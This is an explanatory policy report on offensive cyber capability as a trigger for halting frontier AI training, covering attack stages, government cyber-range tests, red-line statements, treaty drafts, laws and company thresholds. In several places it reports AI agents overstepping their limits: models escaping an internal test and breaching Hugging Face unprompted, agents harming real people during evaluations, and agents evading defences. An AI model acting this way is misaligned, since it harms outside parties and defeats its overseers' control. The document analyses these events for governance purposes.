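# Offensive cyber capability as a trigger for halting frontier AI training

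## How cyberattacks work and what a training halt would stop

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, spy on or disable computer systems without their owners' consent. Intelligence agencies, armies and criminals have had it for decades. AI models now have it too, and some scientists, campaigners, governments and companies have proposed making it a trigger for halting the training of more powerful models. A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to stop or restrict an activity once it is met. The wording varies between proposals, but the condition is usually that a model can, without human direction, find and exploit serious software flaws or attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

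A training halt stops some or all training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It goes further than a limit on release or use, because a company can withhold a finished model from the public and keep training the next one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a trigger for such a halt in its internal rules, and it paused some of its training in 2026.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

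A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Examples include a login page that accepts a malformed password and a database that its owner left open to the internet. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a broader definition that includes weak security procedures and internal controls. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it are separate tasks. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine can take an expert weeks, if it is possible at all.

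When the maker of the software learns of a flaw, it writes a patch, a correction to the code that customers can install. Customers who haven't installed it are still as vulnerable as before, and may be more so, because anyone can study the patch to work out where the flaw was.

A zero-day usually means a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker and has no fix. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* requires the flaw to be "previously unknown" but doesn't specify to whom. The vulnerability-coordination centre CERT/CC lists competing definitions in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*. One requires the flaw to become public before the maker is aware of it, while another requires it to become public before a fix is available, whether or not the maker knew. The choice of definition matters when deciding whether a model that exploited a reported but unfixed flaw has produced a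 zero-day exploit. According to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*, a flaw becomes an "n-day" once it is public.

Security teams rank flaws with a severity score, most often the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. According to Secmons' glossary entry *Zero-Day Vulnerability*, the score reflects factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand and whether a user has to click on something. The base score doesn't account for what the affected system is used for, so the same flaw can score 9.8 on both a hobbyist's web server and a hospital's.

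### From reconnaissance to effect

A cyberattack is a sequence of tasks, which the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) divides into three stages: what happens before exploitation, the initial access, and what happens afterwards. The survey draws on two frameworks that defenders already use, MITRE ATT&CK (a catalogue of attackers' behaviour) and the Cyber Kill Chain.

A cyberattack starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker chooses a target and learns what software it runs, which of its machines face the internet and who works there. Getting in may require an exploit, but a stolen password or a deceived employee is often enough. The first machine seldom holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker spends much of the intrusion gaining higher privileges, collecting credentials and moving from one machine to the next. The final effect might be copied data, files encrypted for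 ransom or a stopped production line. Defenders can interrupt the attack at any stage if they notice it. An attack is end-to-end when nobody directs the steps between the choice of target and the final effect.

Language-model agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps on their own, can now do everything from reconnaissance to taking control of the network in simulated networks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network for testing complete intrusions. It has 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also beat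 a range modelled on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Those networks were weakly defended, and the designers of The Last Ones had planted a route into it. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, has stronger security controls and no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, so the result is better evidence of their ability to spread through a network than of their ability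 to break into one.

There is evidence from real software that AI agents can carry out the entry stage. In OpenAI's own assessment, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser (one that professionals maintain, patch and defend) and chained them so that opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the computer. Agents can also do some of the work of staying hidden. In the open benchmark *AgentCyberRange* (2026), they altered their malicious code to get past a machine's defences.

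No human defenders were watching Zero Energy and responding, so the runs don't show whether the models could escape notice, keep their access or do lasting damage on a live network. Agents have also succeeded outside simulations, however. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any instruction to target it.

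### Where a halt could fall

Companies develop a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data, which takes a very large number of chips and lasts weeks or months. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Much of the model's skill at long, multi-step tasks comes from RL. Staff evaluate the model during training and again at the end. Employees then use it inside the company before it is released to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists three stages, each with different protections: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

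The effect of a halt depends on which stage of training it stops. Halting pretraining prevents a new base model that might be months away, but does little about the model a developer already has. Halting reinforcement learning (RL) acts faster, because it stops an existing model from getting better at the tasks that worry people.

Stopping evaluations is awkward because they are how anyone would learn that the condition for a halt had been met, but tests of hacking skill can themselves do harm. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people, and that on 1 October it said it could resume most of its testing. Developers can also stop using a model internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon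 models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a long-running model from its own staff and later restored limited access.

Restricting a model's release does not halt training. In August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and releasing others more slowly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping."

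Halts also differ in how much training they stop. The narrowest covers one run. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run that August while smaller-scale training continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A wider halt covers all of a company's frontier runs, but leaves its competitors free to catch up. The widest covers all training above a certain size, usually measured in computing operations, whoever does it. That requires a law or a treaty, and someone with the authority to inspect data centres.

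OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning could bring out new capabilities with less training than before. A size limit written to catch enormous pretraining runs might therefore miss a modest amount of reinforcement learning on an existing model.

In all these versions, a test can only detect a capability that some model already has, so the trigger comes after the training that produced it. The halt stops the training of more capable models, but anyone who already has a capable model, whether by licence, download or theft, keeps it.

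### The five parts of a trigger

A workable trigger has to specify the condition, the evidence that would show it has been met, who decides, what activity stops, and what has to be true before it resumes. Proposals tend to focus on the condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, has something on each of these. Its top level for cybersecurity is "Critical".

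| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's version for Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | What a model must be able to do | Build working zero-day exploits, at every severity level, for many hardened critical systems with no human help; or devise and carry out a new kind of end-to-end attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
| Evidence | What would show that it can | OpenAI's own capability evaluations, with outside expert input |
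| Decider | Who makes the call | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders approve or reject, a board committee oversees |
| Activity stopped | What ceases | "Further development" |
| Condition for resuming | What ends the halt | OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

Each row leaves room for argument, for example over how many systems count as "many". After the Hugging Face intrusion, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if escaping onto the internet through an unknown flaw and attacking another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI owed an explanation. His remark appears in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The published wording also fits a narrower reading in the same article, under which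 a model might first have to demonstrate a more severe class of flaw, one that gives control of the operating system's core.

A trigger for halting training has to specify how much certainty it requires. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September it said that Astra met the threshold. Halting training whenever a developer cannot rule out a capability will sometimes stop it unnecessarily, but waiting for a positive finding delays the halt by weeks, which matters a good deal when models improve as fast as they did in 2026.

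OpenAI's arrangement leaves the decision to people whose company loses money by stopping. Their judgment may still be sound, and they have the best access to the model, but their financial interest is an obvious reason to involve an outside tester or a regulator. The proposals differ a great deal on who should decide.

The row on resuming may be the weakest, though it looks the least contentious. Read literally, OpenAI's halt would end once the company had written down an adequate standard, before anyone had built or tested the safeguards. That is probably not the intended reading, because the same document elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. During a later pause, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government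 sites*). Outsiders cannot check how confident OpenAI is. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, had named its conditions beforehand: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. OpenAI moved some way in that direction on 28 September, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

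### Why cyber is an unusual trigger

OpenAI's framework attaches the same halt to biological weapons, but hacking is unusual because defenders want the same skill that would trigger the halt. Someone has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to write an exploit to prove that it matters. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to hunt for misconfigurations in a staging copy of their own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief and possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI has an interest in that view because it sells these models, but it is hard to dispute that attackers and defenders rely on the same skills, so a halt would hold back future tools from both.

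Hacking ability is also unusually easy to test. Testers can have a model attack real software, whereas they can't responsibly let someone make a pathogen to see whether a model helps. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a string of text in a target system and checks whether the model retrieves it. The security-testing firm Irregular also has models attack current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws, and gives them an objective whose achievement can be verified. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported large gains on the firm's easy, medium and hard challenges and no success on the "Elite" ones.

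A cyber trigger could rest on demonstrations, whereas a biological one has to rest largely on expert opinion. But the automatic scoring that makes cyber capability measurable also makes it easy to train, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score. A developer may well approach the threshold just by training its model to be a better programmer.

People who discover zero-days can report them to the product's maker or sell them to government agencies and exploit brokers, according to *What is Zero-Day Vulnerability?* by the security vendor Penetrify. Any halt wider than a single company would depend on governments to enforce it, and some of them already pay for the capability it is meant to hold back.

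## How red-line statements, treaty drafts and laws word the cyber condition

A rule against hacking by AI can forbid a capability, a use or an outcome. A ban on capability prohibits developers from building a model that could black out a city. A ban on use lets them build it but forbids anyone to use it for such an attack. A rule about outcomes applies only when a blackout happens or somebody can foresee one. The choice matters for a training halt because a developer can obey a ban on use while training ever stronger models.

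### The Beijing sentence

In March 2024, senior scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross. The fourth is that no system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks". It covers only attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

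The words "should be able to" make this a rule about capability, so a model that could carry out such an attack crosses the line even if nobody ever asks it to. Under the neighbouring red line on weapons, no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, so a model crosses that line if it coaches an amateur through the design of a nerve agent. The cyber red line leaves out novice uplift, the increase in what an unskilled attacker can achieve with a model's help. A model that coaches the same amateur through a ransomware attack probably doesn't cross it, because the amateur carries out the attack.

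The second half of the sentence is harder to apply. A tester can look for an ability, but losses happen only after a real attack. On a strict reading, nobody could show that a model had crossed the line until it had caused serious losses. The scientists presumably meant that the tester should estimate what the attack would have cost. They gave no figure, though, and a loss that ruins a small firm is trivial for a bank. They also did not say whether an attack is still autonomous when a person picks the target.

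Another of the five red lines forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their ability to cross the other four. A model that hid its hacking skill during tests would therefore violate a separate red line.

Under the statement's enforcement plan, governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice later in 2024, repeated the demand on developers and specified that they would have to convince national authorities. This is closer to a licensing system than to a trigger. It doesn't set out when a run must stop or when it could resume,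 because the forbidden systems are never supposed to be built.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, read the Beijing text that way. Its *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes the scientists as "prohibiting the development" of such systems. But the summary refers to systems that "enable" cyberattacks, and leaves out the statement's references to autonomy and serious losses. Anyone who read only the summary would think the statement covered the ransomware coach.

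### How the wording changed after Beijing

World Economic Forum (2025) material on red lines refers to the Beijing statement and distinguishes harmful uses by people from harmful behaviour by the AI. One of its examples of forbidden behaviour is "breaking into computer systems". The phrase sets no minimum level of damage and, taken literally, would also cover a security company that has a model attack a client's network with the client's permission.

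The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, has no cyber condition. It asks governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Its closest reference to hacking is "national and international security concerns". It lets governments decide where to draw the lines, and suggests that they build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments. A cyber line drawn this way could easily end up copying a company's own threshold.

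At the Athens Roundtable, held in London that December, 76 experts from 16 countries tried to define red lines in more detail. The Future Society, a policy organisation that had helped launch the Global Call, brought them together for a closed session. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* presents the results as ideas with notable support rather than a consensus. Its annex names three unacceptable cyber risks: the facilitation of large-scale attacks, "autonomous zero-day discovery" and the exploitation of flaws in critical infrastructure.

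It is odd to forbid discovering vulnerabilities, since defenders depend on it too. A trigger with this wording would also have been met already, by April 2026, when IDAIS scientists wrote that frontier systems could discover and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

The participants discussed two red lines under the cyber heading, and neither mentions attacks. One would ban the deployment of models that can hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking output. The other would keep models that haven't passed a security audit away from sensitive data and infrastructure. The only passage about halting development is in the chapter on loss of control, where participants suggested that capability thresholds, "yet to be defined", could signal when to slow or stop development.

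The April 2026 text came from the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, and was mostly about cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the declaration's central warning, that groups and individuals with minimal technical capacity would acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The Beijing sentence did not cover this kind of novice uplift.

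The proposed remedy changed too. In the declaration's full text, which Tsinghua University also published, the scientists asked governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and "delayed release". They did not ask for a halt to training. They wanted a legal agreement rather than voluntary promises alone. The delay would give defenders time to repair flaws. It matters most for open-weight models, because their trained parameters cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them.

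Delaying release is a sensible response if the danger is an unskilled criminal with access to a strong model. It does nothing to stop a model from attacking someone from inside the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* says those models were trying to get a good score on a hacking benchmark. A ban on use would not have covered the incident either, unless it included attacks that no person had ordered.

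### Treaty drafts that limit computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose staff expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is far more detailed than any of the statements. The treaty's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and hacking plays little part in it. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need a report in advance and the approval of American and Chinese inspectors on site. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²². The 10²⁴ ceiling is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art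 in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴.

The drafters say they would have preferred to limit capability, but chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A cyber trigger has the same problem. Scher and colleagues also expect controls to be more invasive once a dangerous model exists, because governments then have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

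Their draft contains a capability trigger as a second safeguard for runs under the ceiling. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the treaty's technical body can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it judges that training can safely continue. Serious hacking skill would presumably qualify. "Worrisome" is no more exact than "serious" in the Beijing statement, but the vagueness matters less here because the draft specifies who decides, what stops and who can restart it.

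The draft also lets signatories enforce it through targeted cyber or military operations against a facility that is developing superintelligence, if sanctions and other measures fail. Yet MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes, as a first diplomatic step, that the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The promise covers only use, so both countries could keep building the capability. It is compatible with the enforcement article only if neither country counts data centres as critical infrastructure.

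*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is another draft based on limiting computing power. The campaign group ControlAI focuses on control instead. The executive summary of its plan, *A Narrow Path*, asks countries to immediately prevent the development of AI "that we do not have control of", and to keep superintelligence from being built for 20 years. Under that wording, a successful break-in would be evidence that a model was out of control. In the interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, of ControlAI, complains that intelligence has no measurement science or even a basic measure. Hacking ability is easier to measure than intelligence. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* does mention hacking, but it objects to the release of models, saying that companies let everyone, including America's adversaries, use "cyber-capable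 AI systems" with superficial guardrails.

Even after real incidents, legislators have proposed a condition broader than cyber capability. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in 2026 after a series of "breakout" events involving AI agents. The bill would ban the creation of AI that can surpass human cognition and performance. A model could become dangerous at hacking long before people agreed that it met that threshold.

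### What the laws require

California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, has the most exact wording. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis gives the full cyber item, which covers a cyberattack that the model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", along with conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

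The law's cyber condition requires both a set level of damage and an attack carried out without human supervision. An unsupervised attack that destroys $900 million of property would not meet the damage threshold, and neither would twenty attacks of $100 million each, unless a court treated them as one incident. Whether a week of lost business counts as lost property is open to argument. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the damage and the cyberattack as if either were enough, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

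SB 53 has an advantage over rules that apply only at release, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers "development, storage, use, or deployment" and so includes the risk of an attack from inside a laboratory. But according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a US intelligence agency could use a model for an attack without creating a catastrophic risk in the law's sense.

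Despite this precise wording, the law doesn't halt any training. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains that large developers must publish a framework describing how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state defines that risk, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training altogether.

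New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version counted harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That is a much higher bar than California's, because a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack may be foreseeable and material but is not probable. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes it as closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act leaves out third-party audits and keeps a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. Most of the evidence will therefore come from developers.

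In the European Union's rules on incident reporting, "cyber" refers mainly to attacks on a model rather than attacks by one. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines them in terms of finished AI systems rather than the underlying models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes how the European Commission tried to close this gap. Its guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, has similar wording. This most clearly covers a thief who breaks into a developer and steals a model, though "related to the model" may be loose enough to include a model that breaks into another company. Neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, and reporting an incident does not oblige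 a developer to stop training.

| Text | Condition | Evidence | Decider | Activity stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Capability: autonomous attacks that cause serious loss | Developer's tests, guarantees or proofs | National regulators, subject to international audit | Development and deployment | None |
| Tsinghua University's text of the London declaration | Capability: cyber thresholds still to be agreed | Tests before deployment | Governments and developers set the thresholds jointly | Wider release | Time for risk evaluation and repairs |
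| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | No cyber condition | Lines must be "verifiable" | Governments | Unspecified | None |
| The Future Society, Athens | Mixed: help with attacks, discovery of zero-days, exploitation of flaws | Independent tests before deployment | One proposal: licensed certifiers | Mainly deployment | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Computing power; also "worrisome" capabilities | Inspection of code, data and the model during training | Treaty's technical body | Training above the ceiling; other runs by order | Technical body judges it safe |
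| California Legislature, SB 53 | Outcome: foreseeable risk of a catastrophic unsupervised attack | Developer's published framework | Developer sets its thresholds | Nothing | Not applicable |
| RAISE Act, New York | Close to SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | Developer; a state office administers the act | Nothing | Not applicable |
| EU incident reporting | Outcome: serious breach related to a model | Developer's report | European Commission | Nothing | Not applicable |

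### The Beijing sentence as an enforceable clause

A regulator would have to add a lot to the Beijing sentence before using it to stop a training run. One possible version takes its size and damage figures from SB 53. Its other numbers are placeholders that negotiators would dispute.

1. This clause binds every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting all later training.
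2. The trigger applies when such a model, with its safeguards off and no person directing its steps, takes control of a listed system in at least 3 of 10 attempts. The regulator lists replicas of professionally defended systems whose failure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.
3. A testing body independent of the developer runs the test every four weeks during training, and again before any internal use. If the developer refuses access, the trigger applies.
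4. Within 24 hours, the developer stops all training of that model and of any more capable one, including reinforcement learning. Safety tests and the repair of flaws may continue.
5. Training resumes when the testing body confirms in writing that the developer's containment, monitoring and protection against theft have passed tests that the regulator published beforehand.

The first two items replace existing wording. The first changes "AI system" to a model above a certain size, which inspectors can measure, but this misses a smaller model with unusual hacking skill. The second replaces "resulting in serious financial losses" with a list of systems. The tester no longer has to wait for a loss, but someone has to estimate what the failure of a particular water plant would cost, and experts will disagree.

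The phrase "able to" causes the most difficulty. Under this clause, a model that succeeds one time in ten will usually not set off the trigger, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts with it has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range cost about $168 each, so 20 attempts at that price would cost about $3,400. Failed attempts on a live network might alert the defenders, so the attacker's real chance is probably lower. Even so, a bar of 3 in 10 looks too high. Lowering it to a single success would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also halt some training runs because of a fluke or a badly built test.

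The last three items have no counterpart in the sentence itself. Like the statement's enforcement plan, the rule about refused access puts the burden of proof on developers. MIRI's draft goes further. Under it, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

The clause still doesn't cover novice uplift, which needs a different test, in which unskilled people attempt attacks with and without the model. It also has no exemption for governments, and a country that uses AI for espionage would ask for one before signing.

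### Is vague wording a fault?

Countries sign vague texts more readily than specific ones. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a summit declaration in Delhi that called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate and that critics found it too generic to protect the public. Many of those countries would not have signed a clause like the one above, probably starting with the United States and China, which matter most. Getting rivals to agree that some kind of attack is out of bounds may still be useful, because later negotiators can argue about where the boundary runs instead of whether there should be one.

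Vague wording also lasts longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²³ within two years to restrict the same capability. The phrase "serious financial losses" would not need updating. With a precise test, developers also know what to avoid, so a company could train a model that stays just under the threshold on the listed systems but is dangerous everywhere else.

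Precise wording can also make a rule too narrow. The 1990s protocol on blinding laser weapons, which MIRI's drafters quote as a precedent, bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A similar rule for AI specifically designed for cyberattacks would miss nearly every frontier model, since developers design them as general-purpose tools.

Someone has to interpret a vague rule, usually in a hurry and with a lot of money at stake, and if the text doesn't say who, the developer does it by default. Outsiders interpreted even OpenAI's "Critical" level in two ways after the Hugging Face intrusion, though it is far more specific than the Beijing sentence. Futurism found an IDAIS statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. A rule can also seem to age well only because nobody can prove that a model has broken it. The Future Society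 recorded that many participants in Athens feared red lines would become purely symbolic without technical means to verify them.

Arms control offers ways to combine general wording with precise terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty states the general obligation and leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps like this prevent disputes over the meaning of words. A cyber agreement could keep a sentence like Beijing's in the treaty and list the systems, the number of attempts and the tests in an annex that a technical body updates. Under a similar procedure in MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits on computing power immediately in an emergency, but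 the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

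## Three levels at which the threshold could be set

Whoever fills in such an annex has to decide how much hacking skill is too much. Existing statements, laws and company policies set the limit at one of three levels, or mix them: novice uplift (helping unskilled attackers), expert-level discovery (finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities as well as a professional researcher can) and end-to-end attack (carrying out a whole intrusion with no human directing the steps).

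A model doesn't have to reach these levels in order. It might tutor beginners well but never find a new flaw, or find flaws in browser code but fail to navigate a company's network. An end-to-end attack may not need an unknown flaw. But a model that can carry out a whole attack alone also gives novices a great deal of uplift, since anyone whose instructions it follows only has to name a goal.

### Novice uplift

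A novice-uplift threshold is meant to catch a rise in the number of capable attackers, the danger that the IDAIS scientists warned of in London. Small clinics and schools are often easy to break into, and they stay safe partly because few of the people who would like to extort money from them know how.

The evidence has to come from a trial in which unskilled volunteers attempt attacks with and without the model, and the result depends heavily on what the unaided group may use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a world without generative AI as its baseline, so the unaided group would have to give up chatbots that many people now use every day. The measured effect of the newest model would then include help that older ones already provide. If the baseline is last year's model instead, each new model adds too little to set off the trigger, however much the gains add up over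 time.

Even a large uplift to novices is a weak reason to stop training, because a developer can deny them the capability by keeping the model in-house or training it to refuse. Google's policy follows this logic. When a model reaches one of its misuse thresholds, Google requires safeguards against misuse before external release, but not before internal use or further development. Theft and open-weight release weaken the argument, since either would let outsiders remove the refusals. But the obvious remedies are better security and not releasing the weights. These risks justify a halt only if one expects most of the models companies train to leak.

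### Expert-level discovery

A single flaw in a popular browser exposes everyone who uses that browser. Few people can find such flaws, which limits how many flaws an attacker can collect. A model would cross a discovery threshold if it removed this limit.

Testers can get the evidence without recruiting volunteers by giving the model current software, checking that the flaws it reports are real and new, and running its exploits. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds a comparison with human effort, covering flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find, on average. That time has to be estimated, because a company is unlikely to hire several teams to rediscover a flaw it already knows about.

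Autonomous zero-day discovery is on the Athens list of unacceptable risks, and OpenAI and Meta both have thresholds that mention discovery. Defenders need the same skill, which is a strong objection to stopping training. It is a much weaker objection to restricting access to the model, because a developer can give software makers access first.

### End-to-end attack

If a model can carry out attacks on its own, a gang or an intelligence service could run as many intrusions as it could pay for, without hiring anyone skilled. The model might also attack someone without being asked. OpenAI lists both dangers in its assessment of Astra and notes that the model could act without authorisation during internal development as well as after release. Limits on release can't prevent unauthorised attacks during development, so this level is the best fit for a training halt.

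At this level, the evidence is a series of complete attacks that a model carries out on a defended network without human direction. The Beijing red line, California's definition of catastrophic risk and part of OpenAI's Critical level all refer to attacks of this kind.

A threshold that requires full autonomy will tend to be reached late. If a model does nearly all the work of a ransomware attack and a person supplies one password, the attack isn't fully autonomous, but the damage is the same. By the time a model can manage without the person, criminals may have spent months using its predecessors with a little human help.

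### What the companies have written

OpenAI has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition lists two ways of doing this: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It introduces them with "including", so a model could qualify in some other way. High models need security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release.

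A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems in real use and write working exploits "of all severity levels" for them. It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI distinguishes the levels by the kind of danger. A High model makes existing threats considerably worse, while a Critical one creates a threat "with no ready precedent", and the instruction to halt development applies only at Critical.

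Neither level mentions novices, although OpenAI's High level for biological weapons does. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, comes slightly closer to mentioning them. It turns High and Critical into Tiers 2 and 3, and describes Tier 2 as substantial uplift "to small organizations". Tier 1 covers models that offer no more than public sources do, or that help with known methods of attack.

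These definitions may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI thought its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Most of that framework dates from December 2023. OpenAI was still using the same definition of Critical on 1 September.

Google has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to increase expected harm "at severe scale". Google's threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons specifies uplift to attackers with low to medium resources. The cyber threshold doesn't specify a type of attacker, so help for a skilled team would count as much as help for a beginner. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones to warn that a model may soon reach them. The commentary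 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April 2026 revision but objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

Meta starts from three outcomes, each involving large-scale casualties or significant financial loss: cheaper or easier attacks, automated exploitation of zero-days, and scams run at scale. Its tests are the most concrete of any company's. A model first attempts simple exercises, with ten tries at each. If its chance of at least one success in ten is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower" and stops testing. A model can reach 75 per cent by solving an exercise on only 13 per cent of independent tries (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). One line of the rules says that models scoring *below* the threshold go on to harder tests, but this is presumably a mistake, since the surrounding text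 says the opposite.

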